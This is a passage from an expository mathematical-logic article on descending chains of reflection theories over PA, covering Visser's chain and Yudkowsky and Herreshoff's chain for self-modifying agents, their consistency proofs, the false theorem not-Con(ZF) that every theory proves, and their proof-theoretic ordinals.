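Then one could reason in ZF as follows. If some number n coded a contradiction in ZF, T_n and T_(n+1) would both be PA, and PA would verify this by calculation. PA would therefore prove Con(PA) and be inconsistent, but ZF proves that PA is consistent. So no number codes a contradiction in ZF. ZF would thus prove Con(ZF), which is impossible if ZF is consistent. Conversely, Con(ZF) implies that every T_n has the reflection schema for T_(n+1) among its axioms. The claim that the chain descends for ever is therefore equivalent, in ZF, to Con(ZF). The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay requires only that this claim be unprovable in PA, but for Visser's chain it is also unprovable in ZF.

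### How strong the theory in the guard must be

ZF is far stronger than the argument requires. Let A be the sentence

for every k, RFN^k(PA) is consistent.

The same four steps work if ZF in the guard is replaced by any consistent theory S that extends PA, has axioms that a program can recognise, and proves A. PA already proves that if n is the smallest code of a contradiction in S, then T_0 has the same theorems as RFN^n(PA), and A implies that this theory is consistent. S proves every true Σ1 sentence because it extends PA, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to S.

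The weakest theory of this kind is PA + A. PA is sound, so every level of the tower is sound and A is true, which makes PA + A consistent. S must prove A even though step 1 uses A only under the supposition that S is inconsistent. Step 1 needs S to prove only "if not-Con(S), then A", but any S that proves this implication also proves A. This follows from the argument that gave Con(T_0) in ZF, which applies here because A is also a Π1 sentence.

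PA does not satisfy the requirement, and the chain with PA in its guard is inconsistent by the test for guards in the previous section. The union of all the levels RFN^k(PA) comes much closer, since it proves the consistency of each level separately, but it does not prove A. Any proof of a contradiction in the union uses finitely many axioms, which all belong to a single level, so A is equivalent to the consistency of the union. By Gödel's second theorem, the union does not prove its own consistency. This is another theory that proves every case but not the general statement. The four steps need the general statement because nothing is known about the size of n in step 1.

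Theories of truth give a more natural scale on which to place the requirement. They extend the language of PA with a predicate Tr for the truth of arithmetical sentences. This does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because Tr applies only to sentences that do not contain it. The strength of such a theory depends on its axioms for Tr and on how much induction it allows for formulas containing Tr.

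The weakest axioms are the biconditionals "φ(x) if and only if Tr(φ(x))", one for each arithmetical formula φ. Beklemishev and Pakhomov note that these add no new arithmetical theorems to PA, even with induction for every formula containing Tr. The resulting theory therefore does not prove Con(PA), let alone A, because the axioms treat each formula separately and do not yield general claims such as "every theorem of PA is true".

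Compositional axioms do apply to all sentences at once. For example, one states that the conjunction of any two sentences is true if and only if both are. The theory CT_0[PA] adds such axioms to PA and allows induction for formulas containing Tr only if their quantifiers are bounded, meaning that they range over numbers up to a given limit. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) cites Henryk Kotlarski's result that the arithmetical theorems of CT_0[PA] are the theorems of the union of the levels RFN^k(PA), that is, of PA with uniform reflection iterated ω times, once for each natural number. Since A is an arithmetical sentence that the union does not prove, CT_0[PA] does not prove it either.

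If we keep the compositional axioms and allow induction for every formula containing Tr, the proof for ZF works almost word for word. We show that the axioms of PA are true, that the rules preserve truth, and then, by induction on k, that all theorems of RFN^k(PA) are true. That proof used set theory only to define truth, and here we use Tr instead. The theory with Tr proves A, so it can replace ZF in the guard. We can also start from the biconditionals. Beklemishev and Pakhomov show that if we take a weak arithmetic with the biconditionals and add that theory's reflection schema for all formulas containing Tr, both the compositional axioms and full induction follow.

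Łełyk and Walsh similarly replace ZF in the guard with a weaker theory when they generalize Visser's technique to other forms of soundness. This theory's main axiom asserts all the finite iterations of the relevant consistency principle at once.

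## Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of 2013 and a second consistency proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff arrived at their chain through a question about agents that build other agents, whereas Visser had started from a question about mathematical knowledge. They also proved the chain's consistency differently, using a truth predicate for arithmetic instead of set theory.

### Why an agent would need a chain

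In their 2013 paper, an agent must prove the sentence Safe(b) in its own theory T before it takes an action b. Safe(b) means that b either changes nothing or achieves the agent's goal. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced the paper, explains why the agents rely on proofs rather than statistical tests. If a system modifies itself many times, and each modification has its own small chance of disaster, the chances add up. A proof avoids this risk if its axioms are true.

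Suppose that one of the possible actions is to build a successor, which follows the same rule with a theory T'. The parent cannot go through the successor's actions one by one, because a successor worth building will find some that its parent never considered. All the parent has to go on is that the successor takes an action b only if T' proves Safe(b). To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, it must prove

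for all b, if T' proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).

This is an instance of RFN(T'). If T' is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves the instance for a particular b only if T already proves Safe(b). So the parent would have to prove in advance that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

With the tower of theories RFN^k(PA), a parent that reasons in one level can approve a successor that reasons in the level below, but the line of successors ends at PA. Each successor also proves fewer theorems than its parent. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut, but the player always wins eventually. PA proves this for hydras of any given height, but it cannot prove it for all heights at once, as PA + RFN(PA) can.

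In an endless descending chain, each theory is weaker than the one before, since T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)) and T_(n+1) does not. But in a guarded chain, every T_n contains every level RFN^k(PA) of the tower, which limits how much strength the chain can lose. To show that T_0 contains RFN^k(PA), we start at T_k, which contains PA. T_(k-1) proves reflection for T_k, and therefore for PA, so it contains RFN^1(PA). Repeating this argument one theory at a time up the chain shows, after k steps, that T_0 contains RFN^k(PA).

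### A guard on n alone

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain is the guarded chain described earlier, in which the reflection axioms of T_n depend on ψ(n), the condition that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Their guard requires only ψ(n), whereas Visser's guard G(n) requires ψ(k) for every k up to n.

The two guards give different theories only if ZF is inconsistent. Suppose that 3 is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF and 10 is the next. Visser's theories are then all PA from T_3 on. With the guard on n alone, T_3 and T_10 are PA, but the theories between them form a tower, in which T_9 is RFN^1(PA) and T_4 is RFN^6(PA). The sequence would return to PA infinitely often, because repeating a line in any proof of a contradiction gives a new proof with a larger code.

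If ZF is consistent, the two chains have the same theorems at every index. To prove this, write V_n for Visser's theories, and let E be the statement

for every n, if ψ(k) holds for every k below n, then T_n and V_n have the same theorems.

We use Löb's theorem, so we reason in PA and assume that PA proves E. We take any n such that ψ(k) holds for every k below n.

1. If ψ(n) fails, the extra axioms of T_n are trivially true and V_n is PA by definition, so both theories have exactly the theorems of PA.
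2. If ψ(n) holds, then PA proves ψ(k) for each k up to n by calculation. Together with E, this lets PA prove that T_(n+1) and V_(n+1) have the same theorems. Their reflection schemas are then equivalent in PA, so T_n and V_n have the same theorems.

Hence E holds, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E. If ZF is consistent, ψ(k) holds for every k, so T_n and V_n agree for every n. A consistency proof for either chain therefore applies to both.

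### The theory T+

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's consistency proof takes place in the theory T+, which is PA with the truth predicate Tr and its compositional axioms from the previous section. Besides the axiom for conjunctions, there is one for each of the other ways to build a sentence. An equation between two numerical terms is true if and only if the terms have the same value. The sentence not-φ is true if and only if φ is not true. "For all x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n. T+ also has induction for every formula that contains Tr.

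From these axioms T+ proves, for each formula φ, that φ(x) holds if and only if the sentence φ(x) is true. It can therefore replace "the sentence ψ(n) is true" with ψ(n) itself. The truth predicate is necessary because the proof has to refer to the truth of arbitrary sentences, such as the fifth line of some proof, which PA cannot express.

### The first false line

Reason in T+, and suppose that T_0 is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T_0. The lines of this proof may contain free variables, so we call a line true if it is true for all values of its variables. The last line, 0 = 1, is false, so the proof has a first false line, L. We now rule out all but one of the possible reasons for L's place in the proof.

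1. L is an axiom of pure logic, such as "φ or not-φ". The compositional axioms imply that all of these are true, so L would be true.
2. L follows from earlier lines by a rule. The earlier lines are true and the rules preserve truth. For instance, if χ and χ → L are both true, the compositional axioms imply that L is true.
3. L is one of the basic axioms of PA for addition, multiplication and "the next number". T+ has these axioms too, so it proves that they are true.
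4. L is an induction axiom of PA for some formula φ. Suppose that φ(0) is true, and that φ(x+1) is true whenever φ(x) is. Induction in T+ for the formula "φ(x) is true" then shows that φ(x) is true for every x, so L is true. This one argument covers all formulas φ.
5. L is a reflection axiom of T_0.

Only the last case can occur. L is then the sentence

if ψ(0), then (for all z, if T_1 proves φ(z), then φ(z))

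for some formula φ. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Hence ψ(0) holds, and there is a number z such that T_1 proves φ(z) although φ(z) is false.

So T_1 proves a false sentence, though this sentence need not be a contradiction. That doesn't matter, because the argument used 0 = 1 only as an example of a false theorem, and nothing in it was special to T_0. The same reasoning shows in T+ that

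for every n, if T_n proves a false sentence, then ψ(n) holds and T_(n+1) proves a false sentence.

By induction on n, every T_n proves a false sentence if T_0 does. Therefore ψ(n) holds for every n, which means that no number codes a contradiction in ZF. T+ thus proves "if T_0 proves a false sentence, then ZF is consistent", and in particular

if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

Suppose again that 3 codes a contradiction in ZF. The guard of T_3 fails, so its reflection axioms are true, and T_3 has no false theorems. T_2 could have a false theorem only if T_3 had one, so T_2 has none either, and the same argument applies to T_1 and then T_0. This agrees with the earlier calculation that T_0 would be RFN^3(PA), which is sound.

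Every theory in the sequence could prove something false, because the proof of a false sentence in T_(n+1) can be much longer than the proof in T_n that led to it. The endless descent alone is therefore not a contradiction, as it would be if each step produced a smaller positive whole number. In the simplest chain, every theory does prove something false, and the argument shows only that T_1 proves something false if T_0 does, and so on. With the guards in place, each step also yields a fact about ZF.

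### Why T+ cannot prove that ZF is consistent

If ZF is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the implication that T+ proves is true whether or not T_0 is consistent, so its truth alone does not rule out an inconsistent T_0. The proof instead uses what T+ could prove if T_0 were inconsistent. T+ would then prove not-Con(T_0), as ZF would in the earlier proof, and from this and the implication it would prove Con(ZF).

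If ZF is consistent, T+ does not prove Con(ZF). This does not follow merely from the fact that PA does not prove Con(ZF), because T+ proves sentences of arithmetic that PA does not, including Con(PA). So we compare T+ with ZF. ZF can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, and if we read Tr according to this definition, every axiom of T+ becomes a theorem of ZF. This includes the induction axioms that contain Tr, because each formula containing Tr now defines a set of natural numbers, and ZF proves induction for every such set. ZF therefore proves every arithmetical theorem of T+. If T+ proved Con(ZF), ZF would prove it too, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent.

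So if ZF is consistent, T+ does not prove Con(ZF), and T_0 is consistent. The other theories are then consistent by the same argument as for Visser's chain, since each T_n proves the Π1 sentence Con(T_(n+1)).

### How much induction the descent needs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's list of axioms for T+ contains the axioms for truth and the statement that every theorem of PA is true. It does not explicitly include induction for formulas containing the truth predicate, and the proof requires more of this induction than the listed axioms supply.

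The listed axioms do supply some induction. According to *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020), Kotlarski showed that the compositional axioms, together with the statement that every theorem of PA is true, yield induction for formulas that contain Tr and have only bounded quantifiers. The resulting theory is equivalent to CT_0[PA], described above as too weak for Visser's guard.

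This is enough to find the first false line of a single proof. One way to see this is that a proof has only finitely many lines, so there is a limit to the complexity of its formulas. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* credits Łełyk with showing that CT_0[PA] proves that the true sentences are closed under proofs. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* shows that CT_0[PA] is also equivalent to the compositional axioms with full induction for truth restricted to sentences below any fixed complexity.

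The descent is different because it uses a proof in each of T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., and no single bound need cover all of these proofs. Its induction is on the statement "some theorem of T_n is false", which begins with the unbounded quantifier "there is a proof". Induction for formulas with one such quantifier in front is enough for the whole argument.

The listed axioms alone cannot prove the same implication, "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose they did. The implication is a sentence of arithmetic, and by Kotlarski's theorem every arithmetical theorem of CT_0[PA] is a theorem of some level RFN^k(PA). T_0 contains all these levels, so it would prove the implication too. T_0 also proves the false sentence not-Con(ZF), as the next section shows, so it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem T_0 would then be inconsistent, but the proof through ZF has already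 shown that T_0 is consistent if ZF is.

The gap is easy to repair, since nothing prevents us from giving T+ the missing induction. The comparison with ZF already allowed for it.

### The assumptions of the two proofs

Both proofs assume that ZF is consistent and show that an inconsistency in T_0 would give a proof of Con(ZF) in a theory that cannot prove it. They differ in which theory proves "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". In the earlier proof it is ZF, which proves that T_0 coincides with a level of the tower if ZF is inconsistent. In the second proof it is T+, which is much weaker than ZF and does not refer to the tower.

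It is still stronger than necessary. Let A be, as before, the sentence "for every k, RFN^k(PA) is consistent". As the previous section showed, PA + A proves the implication in the form "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent". The union of all the levels RFN^k(PA) does not prove the implication, by the argument just given about T_0. So proving it takes slightly more than that union, and PA + A is enough.

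This affects which theories S can replace ZF in the guard, because the proof in T+ works only if T+ does not prove Con(S). That excludes PA + A, since T+ proves A and proves that every theorem of PA + A is true, and so proves that PA + A is consistent. The method of the previous section allows PA + A, so the first-false-line argument needs a stronger theory in the guard than that method does.

Proving only that T_0 is consistent does not require assuming that ZF is consistent. T+ proves Con(T_0) outright, as ZF does, and by the same method. Working in T+, suppose that T_0 is inconsistent. Then ZF is consistent, by the descent. But T+, and therefore ZF, also proves Con(ZF), so ZF is inconsistent, a contradiction. Anyone who accepts T+ can therefore accept that T_0 is consistent, whatever they think about set theory. As in Visser's chain, the consistency of ZF matters for whether the chain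 continues.

### The chain as a model for agents

According to the paper's abstract, which the announcement reproduces, "technical methods" can avoid the obstacle Löb's theorem creates but only partially address the underlying puzzles. The announcement describes the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defends the work on the grounds that anyone who cannot solve such simplified problems is also far from building a stable self-modifying system. The chain does poorly even by the announcement's own standard that a proof's axioms be true, because some of the reflection axioms in T_0 are false.

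Abram Demski, who continued to work on agents that approve their successors, later lost interest in this approach. He explained in the comments on his post *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, he now models trust with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and asks when one reasoner using this method should trust another.

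## What the theories in these chains prove, true and false

We assume from here on that ZF is consistent, except where an argument supposes the opposite. Under this assumption, Visser's chain and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain have the same theorems at every index, so we can write T_n for the theories of either one. Both consistency proofs show that these theories do not prove 0 = 1, but they give little information about what the theories do prove. The theories are much stronger than PA, and they all prove the same false sentence.

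### T_0 contains all the others

By reflection, T_n proves every theorem of T_(n+1). It also proves Con(T_(n+1)), which T_(n+1) does not prove. T_0 therefore contains every theory in the chain.

T_n cannot be obtained by adding finitely many axioms to T_(n+1). Since finitely many axioms can be joined into one with "and", it is enough to rule out adding a single sentence θ. Suppose T_(n+1) + θ were consistent and proved all of RFN(T_(n+1)). One instance of the schema is "if T_(n+1) proves not-θ, then not-θ". With θ as an axiom, T_(n+1) + θ would then prove that T_(n+1) does not prove not-θ. This means that T_(n+1) + θ would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, contrary to assumption.

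A commenter on a post by Fallenstein objected that there is no reason to use T_1 if T_0 contains everything. One can always merge a computable sequence of theories into a single theory, the commenter wrote, so there was never any hope that such a sequence could be useful to an AI. *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (MIRI, 2013) referred readers to this post if they wanted to discuss MIRI's workshop results.

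Fallenstein agreed that T_0 is the merged theory, but answered that the same objection would rule out using any sound theory, including PA and T_0 itself, since T_0 + Con(T_0) is stronger than T_0. The sequence also allows something that T_0 by itself does not, because an agent that uses T_0 can construct one that uses T_1 but not one that uses T_0.

The first reply needs T_0 + Con(T_0) to be consistent, which we cannot assume for an unsound theory. PA + not-Con(PA), for example, proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction. But T_0 + Con(T_0) is consistent. To see this, let T_(-1) be PA + RFN(T_0). If ZF were inconsistent and n were the smallest code of a contradiction, T_(-1) would have the same theorems as RFN^(n+1)(PA), which ZF proves to be consistent. The four steps of the proof for Visser's chain then show that T_(-1) is consistent, and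 T_(-1) contains T_0 + Con(T_0). The same construction gives T_(-2), T_(-3) and so on, so T_0 is the strongest theory only because we started the chain there.

The commenter also doubted whether T_n contains T_(n+1) if the theories are not true. Fallenstein replied that the argument does not assume soundness, only that a program can list the theorems of T_(n+1), that T_n extends PA, and that T_n has the reflection schema.

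### Goodstein sequences and transfinite induction

Every T_n contains every level RFN^k(PA) of the tower, as the previous section showed. A theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944 illustrates what this adds to PA. To build a Goodstein sequence, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents, and their exponents, in the same way. We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, which is 2^2, it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and keeps growing for a very long time. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps the sequence from 4 takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits.

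The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, with ω·2, ω^2 and ω^ω further along. No sequence of ordinals descends forever. In each term of a Goodstein sequence, we replace the current base with ω. So 4 = 2^2 becomes ω^ω, 26 = 3^2·2 + 3·2 + 2 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 = 4^2·2 + 4·2 + 1 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1. Raising the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. The ordinals therefore descend for as long as the sequence lasts, so the sequence must end.

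For a single starting number m, the proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0 needs only the ordinals below some tower ω^(ω^(...)) of fixed height, and Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can carry out the argument for each such tower. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, which covers every m. But the proofs for the different towers all follow one recipe that PA can formalize, so PA proves "for every m, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0". Reflection for PA turns this into the theorem itself, so every T_n proves it.

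Transfinite induction measures the strength of the theories more exactly. Transfinite induction up to an ordinal α is the schema that states, for every formula φ, that if φ holds of an ordinal below α whenever it holds of all smaller ordinals, then φ holds of every ordinal below α. Arithmetic can express this for the ordinals used here by coding them as numbers. The ordinal ε_0 is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Gentzen showed that PA proves transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε_0, but not up to ε_0 itself.

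By a theorem of Kreisel and Lévy, adding RFN(PA) to PA has the same effect as adding transfinite induction up to ε_0. One direction is proved as for Goodstein's theorem. PA proves that it proves induction up to each ordinal below ε_0, and reflection then gives all these cases at once. The next ordinal of this kind, ε_1, is the limit of a new series of towers starting from ε_0 + 1, and PA with induction up to ε_0 proves induction up to every ordinal below ε_1. Another round of reflection gives induction up to ε_1, and so on. RFN^k(PA) thus proves transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε_k, and each T_n proves it up to every ordinal below ε_ω, the limit of ε_0, ε_1, ε_2, ...

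All these theorems are true, because they come from the sound levels of the tower.

### Every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent

Let χ be the sentence

for every n, T_n proves not-Con(ZF).

We show that PA proves "if PA proves χ, then χ". Reason in PA, assume that PA proves χ, and take any n.

1. T_n proves χ, because T_n contains PA.
2. T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves not-Con(ZF), from 1.
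3. T_n proves "if ψ(n), then not-Con(ZF)", from 2 and the reflection axiom for the sentence not-Con(ZF).
4. T_n proves "if not-ψ(n), then not-Con(ZF)", because not-ψ(n) means that n codes a contradiction in ZF.
5. T_n proves not-Con(ZF), from 3 and 4.

Since n was arbitrary, χ holds. By Löb's theorem PA proves χ, and PA is sound, so every T_n proves not-Con(ZF). The same argument works with Visser's guard G(n), because G(n) also fails only if some number codes a contradiction in ZF.

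The argument is the one that showed the simplest chain to be inconsistent, with not-Con(ZF) in place of 0 = 1. The guard requires this change at line 4. PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n, so for a general n, T_n must also reach the conclusion in the case where the guard fails. In that case it can prove not-Con(ZF) but not 0 = 1. The argument keeps every index fixed instead of turning a proof in one theory into a proof in the next, so it does not need the uniqueness theorem that Sawin and Fallenstein proved and Stiennon wrote up. The shifting argument for the simplest chain did need that theorem.

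The result also follows from the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. Add Con(ZF) to every theory in the chain. For every n, PA proves that Con(ZF) implies ψ(n), so T_n + Con(ZF) proves every instance of the reflection schema for T_(n+1). If T_(n+1) + Con(ZF) were inconsistent, T_(n+1) would prove not-Con(ZF), and by reflection not-Con(ZF) would hold, contradicting the added axiom. So T_n + Con(ZF) proves that T_(n+1) + Con(ZF) is consistent, and PA proves that this is so for every n. By the theorem, no chain of consistent theories has this property. The enlarged theories are therefore inconsistent, which means that T_n proves not-Con(ZF).

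The proof of not-Con(ZF) in T_0 is finite and uses a single reflection axiom. It consists of the PA-proof of χ, the special case that T_1 proves not-Con(ZF), and the axiom

if ψ(0), then (if T_1 proves not-Con(ZF), then not-Con(ZF)).

No contradiction in ZF appears in it. The proof in T_1 likewise relies on T_2 proving the sentence, the proof in T_2 relies on T_3 proving it, and no proof of the sentence in the sequence has any other basis.

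The displayed axiom of T_0 is false, because ψ(0) holds and T_1 proves not-Con(ZF), but ZF is consistent. So the presumption that Visser says descending hierarchies rest on is wrong in this chain. As Łełyk and Walsh point out, the theories are not 1-consistent, and the true Π1 sentence that each of them contradicts is Con(ZF). A cleverer guard would not help, because if each theory in a chain extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all the theories have only nonstandard models, as Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *The Procrastination Paradox*.

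### Guard theories that are too weak

The proof of χ uses only one fact about ZF, that a program can check ZF's proofs. If we replace ZF in the guard with another theory S, every T_n proves not-Con(S). This gives a quick way to find theories that cannot be used.

If S is PA, then T_0 proves not-Con(PA). But PA is consistent, so the guard holds at every index and T_0 contains RFN(PA). T_0 therefore also proves Con(PA), which makes it inconsistent. We reached the same conclusion earlier by showing that the contradictory theories solve the equations of this chain, but this argument also identifies two sentences that contradict each other.

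This method also excludes guards that the earlier test does not catch. With S = PA + RFN(PA), the contradictory theories are not a solution, because PA + Con(PA) does not prove Con(S). But T_0 contains RFN^2(PA), which proves Con(S), and the argument above shows that T_0 also proves not-Con(S). So the chain is still inconsistent, although PA does not prove the single statement that every T_n is inconsistent. Every level RFN^k(PA) fails as a guard for the same reason.

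T_0 proves that each level is consistent, but this does not yet contradict the inconsistency of the union of all the levels. We argue in PA. Suppose the union is inconsistent, and let c be the smallest code of a contradiction in it. The proof with code c uses axioms from finitely many levels, and all of them lie in the highest of these levels, RFN^j(PA). Since the axioms of a level mention its index, and a code is larger than the numbers mentioned in what it codes, j is smaller than c. By the calculation for chains that end, T_1 has the same theorems as RFN^(c-1)(PA), which contains RFN^j(PA), so T_1 is inconsistent. PA thus proves that if the union is inconsistent, so is T_1. Since T_0 proves both that the union is inconsistent and Con(T_1), T_0 is inconsistent.

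So the union of the tower's levels is too weak to serve in the guard, even though it is sound and much stronger than PA. The proof for Visser's chain showed that PA + A can serve there, where A is, as before, the sentence "for every k, RFN^k(PA) is consistent".

### A model in which the chain ends

T_0 is consistent, so it has a model, which we can describe fairly concretely. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF does not prove Con(ZF), so ZF + not-Con(ZF) is consistent and has a model N. N has its own natural numbers, which form a model M of arithmetic. According to M, some element of M codes a contradiction in ZF. Let e be the smallest such element. It is larger than every ordinary number, because for each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a contradiction in ZF.

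Everything that ZF proves about chains that end is true in N. In N, Visser's T_e is PA, T_(e-1) is RFN^1(PA), T_(e-2) is RFN^2(PA), and T_0 is RFN^e(PA). ZF also proves that every theorem of every level of the tower is true of the natural numbers, which in N are M. If T_0 actually proves a sentence φ, then "T_0 proves φ" is a true Σ1 sentence and so holds in N, which makes φ true of M. Hence M is a model of T_0 and of every other theory in the chain. This is a third proof that T_0 is consistent, and it also shows that every theorem of T_0 is a theorem of ZF + not-Con(ZF).

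In M the chain has e steps, and e is finite from within M. No ordinary number of steps leads down from T_0 through T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on to T_e, or up from T_e through RFN^1(PA), RFN^2(PA), RFN^3(PA) and so on to T_0. Some theories in between, such as the one with index e/2, rounded down, are infinitely many ordinary steps from both ends.

We do not need a model to see that the chain ends according to T_0. PA proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_n is PA from some n on in Visser's chain, and T_0 proves that ZF is inconsistent. So T_0 proves "for some n, T_n has the same theorems as PA, and so has T_(n+1)". It also proves Con(PA), from which it follows by Gödel's second theorem, formalized, that PA does not prove Con(PA). T_0 therefore proves

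for some n, T_n does not prove Con(T_(n+1)).

At the same time, T_0 proves "T_0 proves Con(T_1)", "T_1 proves Con(T_2)" and every other sentence of this kind, since they are all true Σ1 sentences. It is familiar that a consistent theory can prove every case of a general statement without proving the statement itself. T_0 is consistent and proves every case, but it also proves that the general statement is false. Every other theory in the chain proves this too, so they all prove that the endless chain is finite.

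Because N is a model of ZF, the sentence A holds in M, so in M the tower RFN^k(PA) remains consistent past k = e. But T_0 does not prove A, so A fails in some models of T_0. If T_0 did prove A, it could prove that ZF is inconsistent, that T_0 is therefore a level of the tower, and that by A this level is consistent. It would then prove Con(T_0), contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By the same theorem, there are models of T_0 in which T_0 is inconsistent. In these models, e is the first inconsistent level of the tower, because T_0 is RFN^e(PA) and T_0 proves Con(T_1), where T_1 is RFN^(e-1)(PA).

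### Which theorems are true

Every T_n is a consistent extension of PA, so all its Π1 theorems are true. These include Con(T_(n+1)), the consistency of each level of the tower, and any theorem of the form "this program never halts". The reflection axioms for Π1 formulas are also true, since they are equivalent to the consistency of the next theory.

The Σ1 theorems include every true Σ1 sentence and some false ones. For example, T_0 proves that a program which searches the proofs of ZF for a contradiction will halt. We can rely on T_0 when it proves that a program never halts, but when it proves that a program halts, we know only that T_0 does not prove the opposite. Running the program can't show that the theorem is false, because the program might take longer to halt than we have waited.

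The theories prove both true and false Π2 sentences, which are sentences of the form "for every number there is another such that ...". Goodstein's theorem is one of the true ones. A false one is "for every m, some number greater than m codes a contradiction in ZF", which follows from not-Con(ZF) because repeating a line in a proof gives a longer proof. Proving that a theory is consistent does not show which of its Π2 theorems are true. We know that Goodstein's theorem is true because a sound theory, PA + RFN(PA), proves it.

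All the false theorems have one source. We saw that T+, the theory of arithmetical truth in which the second consistency proof takes place, proves that if T_0 has a false theorem, then ZF is consistent. In other words, T+ proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then all theorems of T_0 are true. So for every theorem φ of T_0, T+ proves

if not-Con(ZF), then φ.

T+ is sound, so every theorem of T_0 follows from true principles and the single false assumption that ZF is inconsistent. If T+ can also prove a theorem φ of T_0 from the opposite assumption, Con(ZF), then φ holds in either case, so T+ proves it outright and it is true. Con(T_1) passes this test because T+ proves Con(T_0) and T_0 contains T_1. The sentence not-Con(ZF) fails it, because if it passed, T+ would prove a false sentence.

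### Do all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal?

The chain descends strictly, but all its theories contain the same infinite tower. Logicians often compare the strength of theories by assigning each an ordinal. For the related chain that uses consistency statements in place of reflection, Fallenstein argued that these ordinals are eventually constant. Each theory contains the next, so the ordinal never increases along the chain, and it can decrease only finitely many times because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. According to the note, this holds for "any sensible definition of proof-theoretic ordinal", and an agent far enough along the chain can have arbitrarily many successors of similar mathematical strength. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories in that chain have the ordinal of PA, ε_0, but had not had time to check.

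The proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory is usually defined using linear orderings of the natural numbers that a program can check. An ordering is well-founded if it has no infinite descending sequence, and a well-founded linear ordering has an ordinal as its length. To express well-foundedness in arithmetic, we add a symbol X for an arbitrary property of numbers, allow X in the induction and reflection axioms, and assume nothing else about it. A theory proves an ordering well-founded if it proves transfinite induction along the ordering for X. The theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is the smallest ordinal greater than the lengths of all the orderings that it proves well-founded. By Gentzen's work, the ordinal of PA is ε_0.

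Fallenstein's conjecture is correct under this definition. Kreisel observed that adding true sentences that do not contain X to a theory such as PA does not change its ordinal, and the consistency chain adds only such sentences to PA.

Under this definition, the theories in the reflection chains do not have the ordinals that Fallenstein's argument requires. One ordering that a program can check consists of the natural numbers in reverse, with 1 before 0 and 2 before 1, leaving out every number larger than the first one that codes a contradiction in ZF. T_0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, so it proves that this ordering is finite and therefore well-founded. But no number codes a contradiction in ZF, so every natural number remains, and 0, 1, 2, ... is an infinite descending sequence. The ordering has no ordinal as its length, so there is no smallest ordinal greater than all the lengths.

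Ignoring orderings that are not in fact well-founded does not fix the definition, because it makes the ordinals far too large. Suppose we take any checkable well-founded linear ordering, however long, and keep a number k only if no number up to k codes a contradiction in ZF and the ordering is linear on the numbers up to k. Every k passes this test, so the ordering has not changed. But T_0 proves that only finitely many numbers pass, and PA can prove that any finite linear ordering is well-founded. So T_0 proves that the ordering, described this way, is well-founded, and so does every other T_n. All the theories then have the same ordinal, the first one that is too long for any checkable ordering. By the same argument, PA + not-Con(PA) has this ordinal too, although it proves little of interest beyond PA.

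A more useful definition allows only the standard coding of ordinals by numbers, which excludes truncated orderings, and measures a theory by the ordinals up to which it proves transfinite induction. Every T_n proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below ε_ω, but not up to ε_ω itself. PA with transfinite induction up to ε_ω proves the sentence A, which states that the union of the levels RFN^k(PA) is consistent. T_0 does not prove A, and neither do the later theories, since T_0 contains them. So all the theories in the reflection chains have the ordinal ε_ω, from the first index on.

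We can also ask how much transfinite induction must be added to PA to prove that T_n is consistent. The answer is again ε_ω. Induction up to any smaller ordinal is not enough, because T_n proves it but does not prove its own consistency. Induction up to ε_ω is enough because it implies A, and PA + A proves Con(T_0) by considering separately the cases where ZF is inconsistent and where it is consistent, as in the earlier proof of Con(T_0) in ZF.

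T_0 and T_1000 are equally strong by either of these measures, although T_0 proves the soundness of T_1, T_1 proves the soundness of T_2, and so on down to T_1000.

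## Chains of true theories that prove only the consistency of the next

The theories in the reflection chains are unsound because some of their reflection axioms for sentences more complicated than Π1 are false. A theory that has to prove only the consistency of the next needs none of those axioms, and every theory in such a chain can be sound. Logicians knew this before Visser built his chain.

### Gaifman's question

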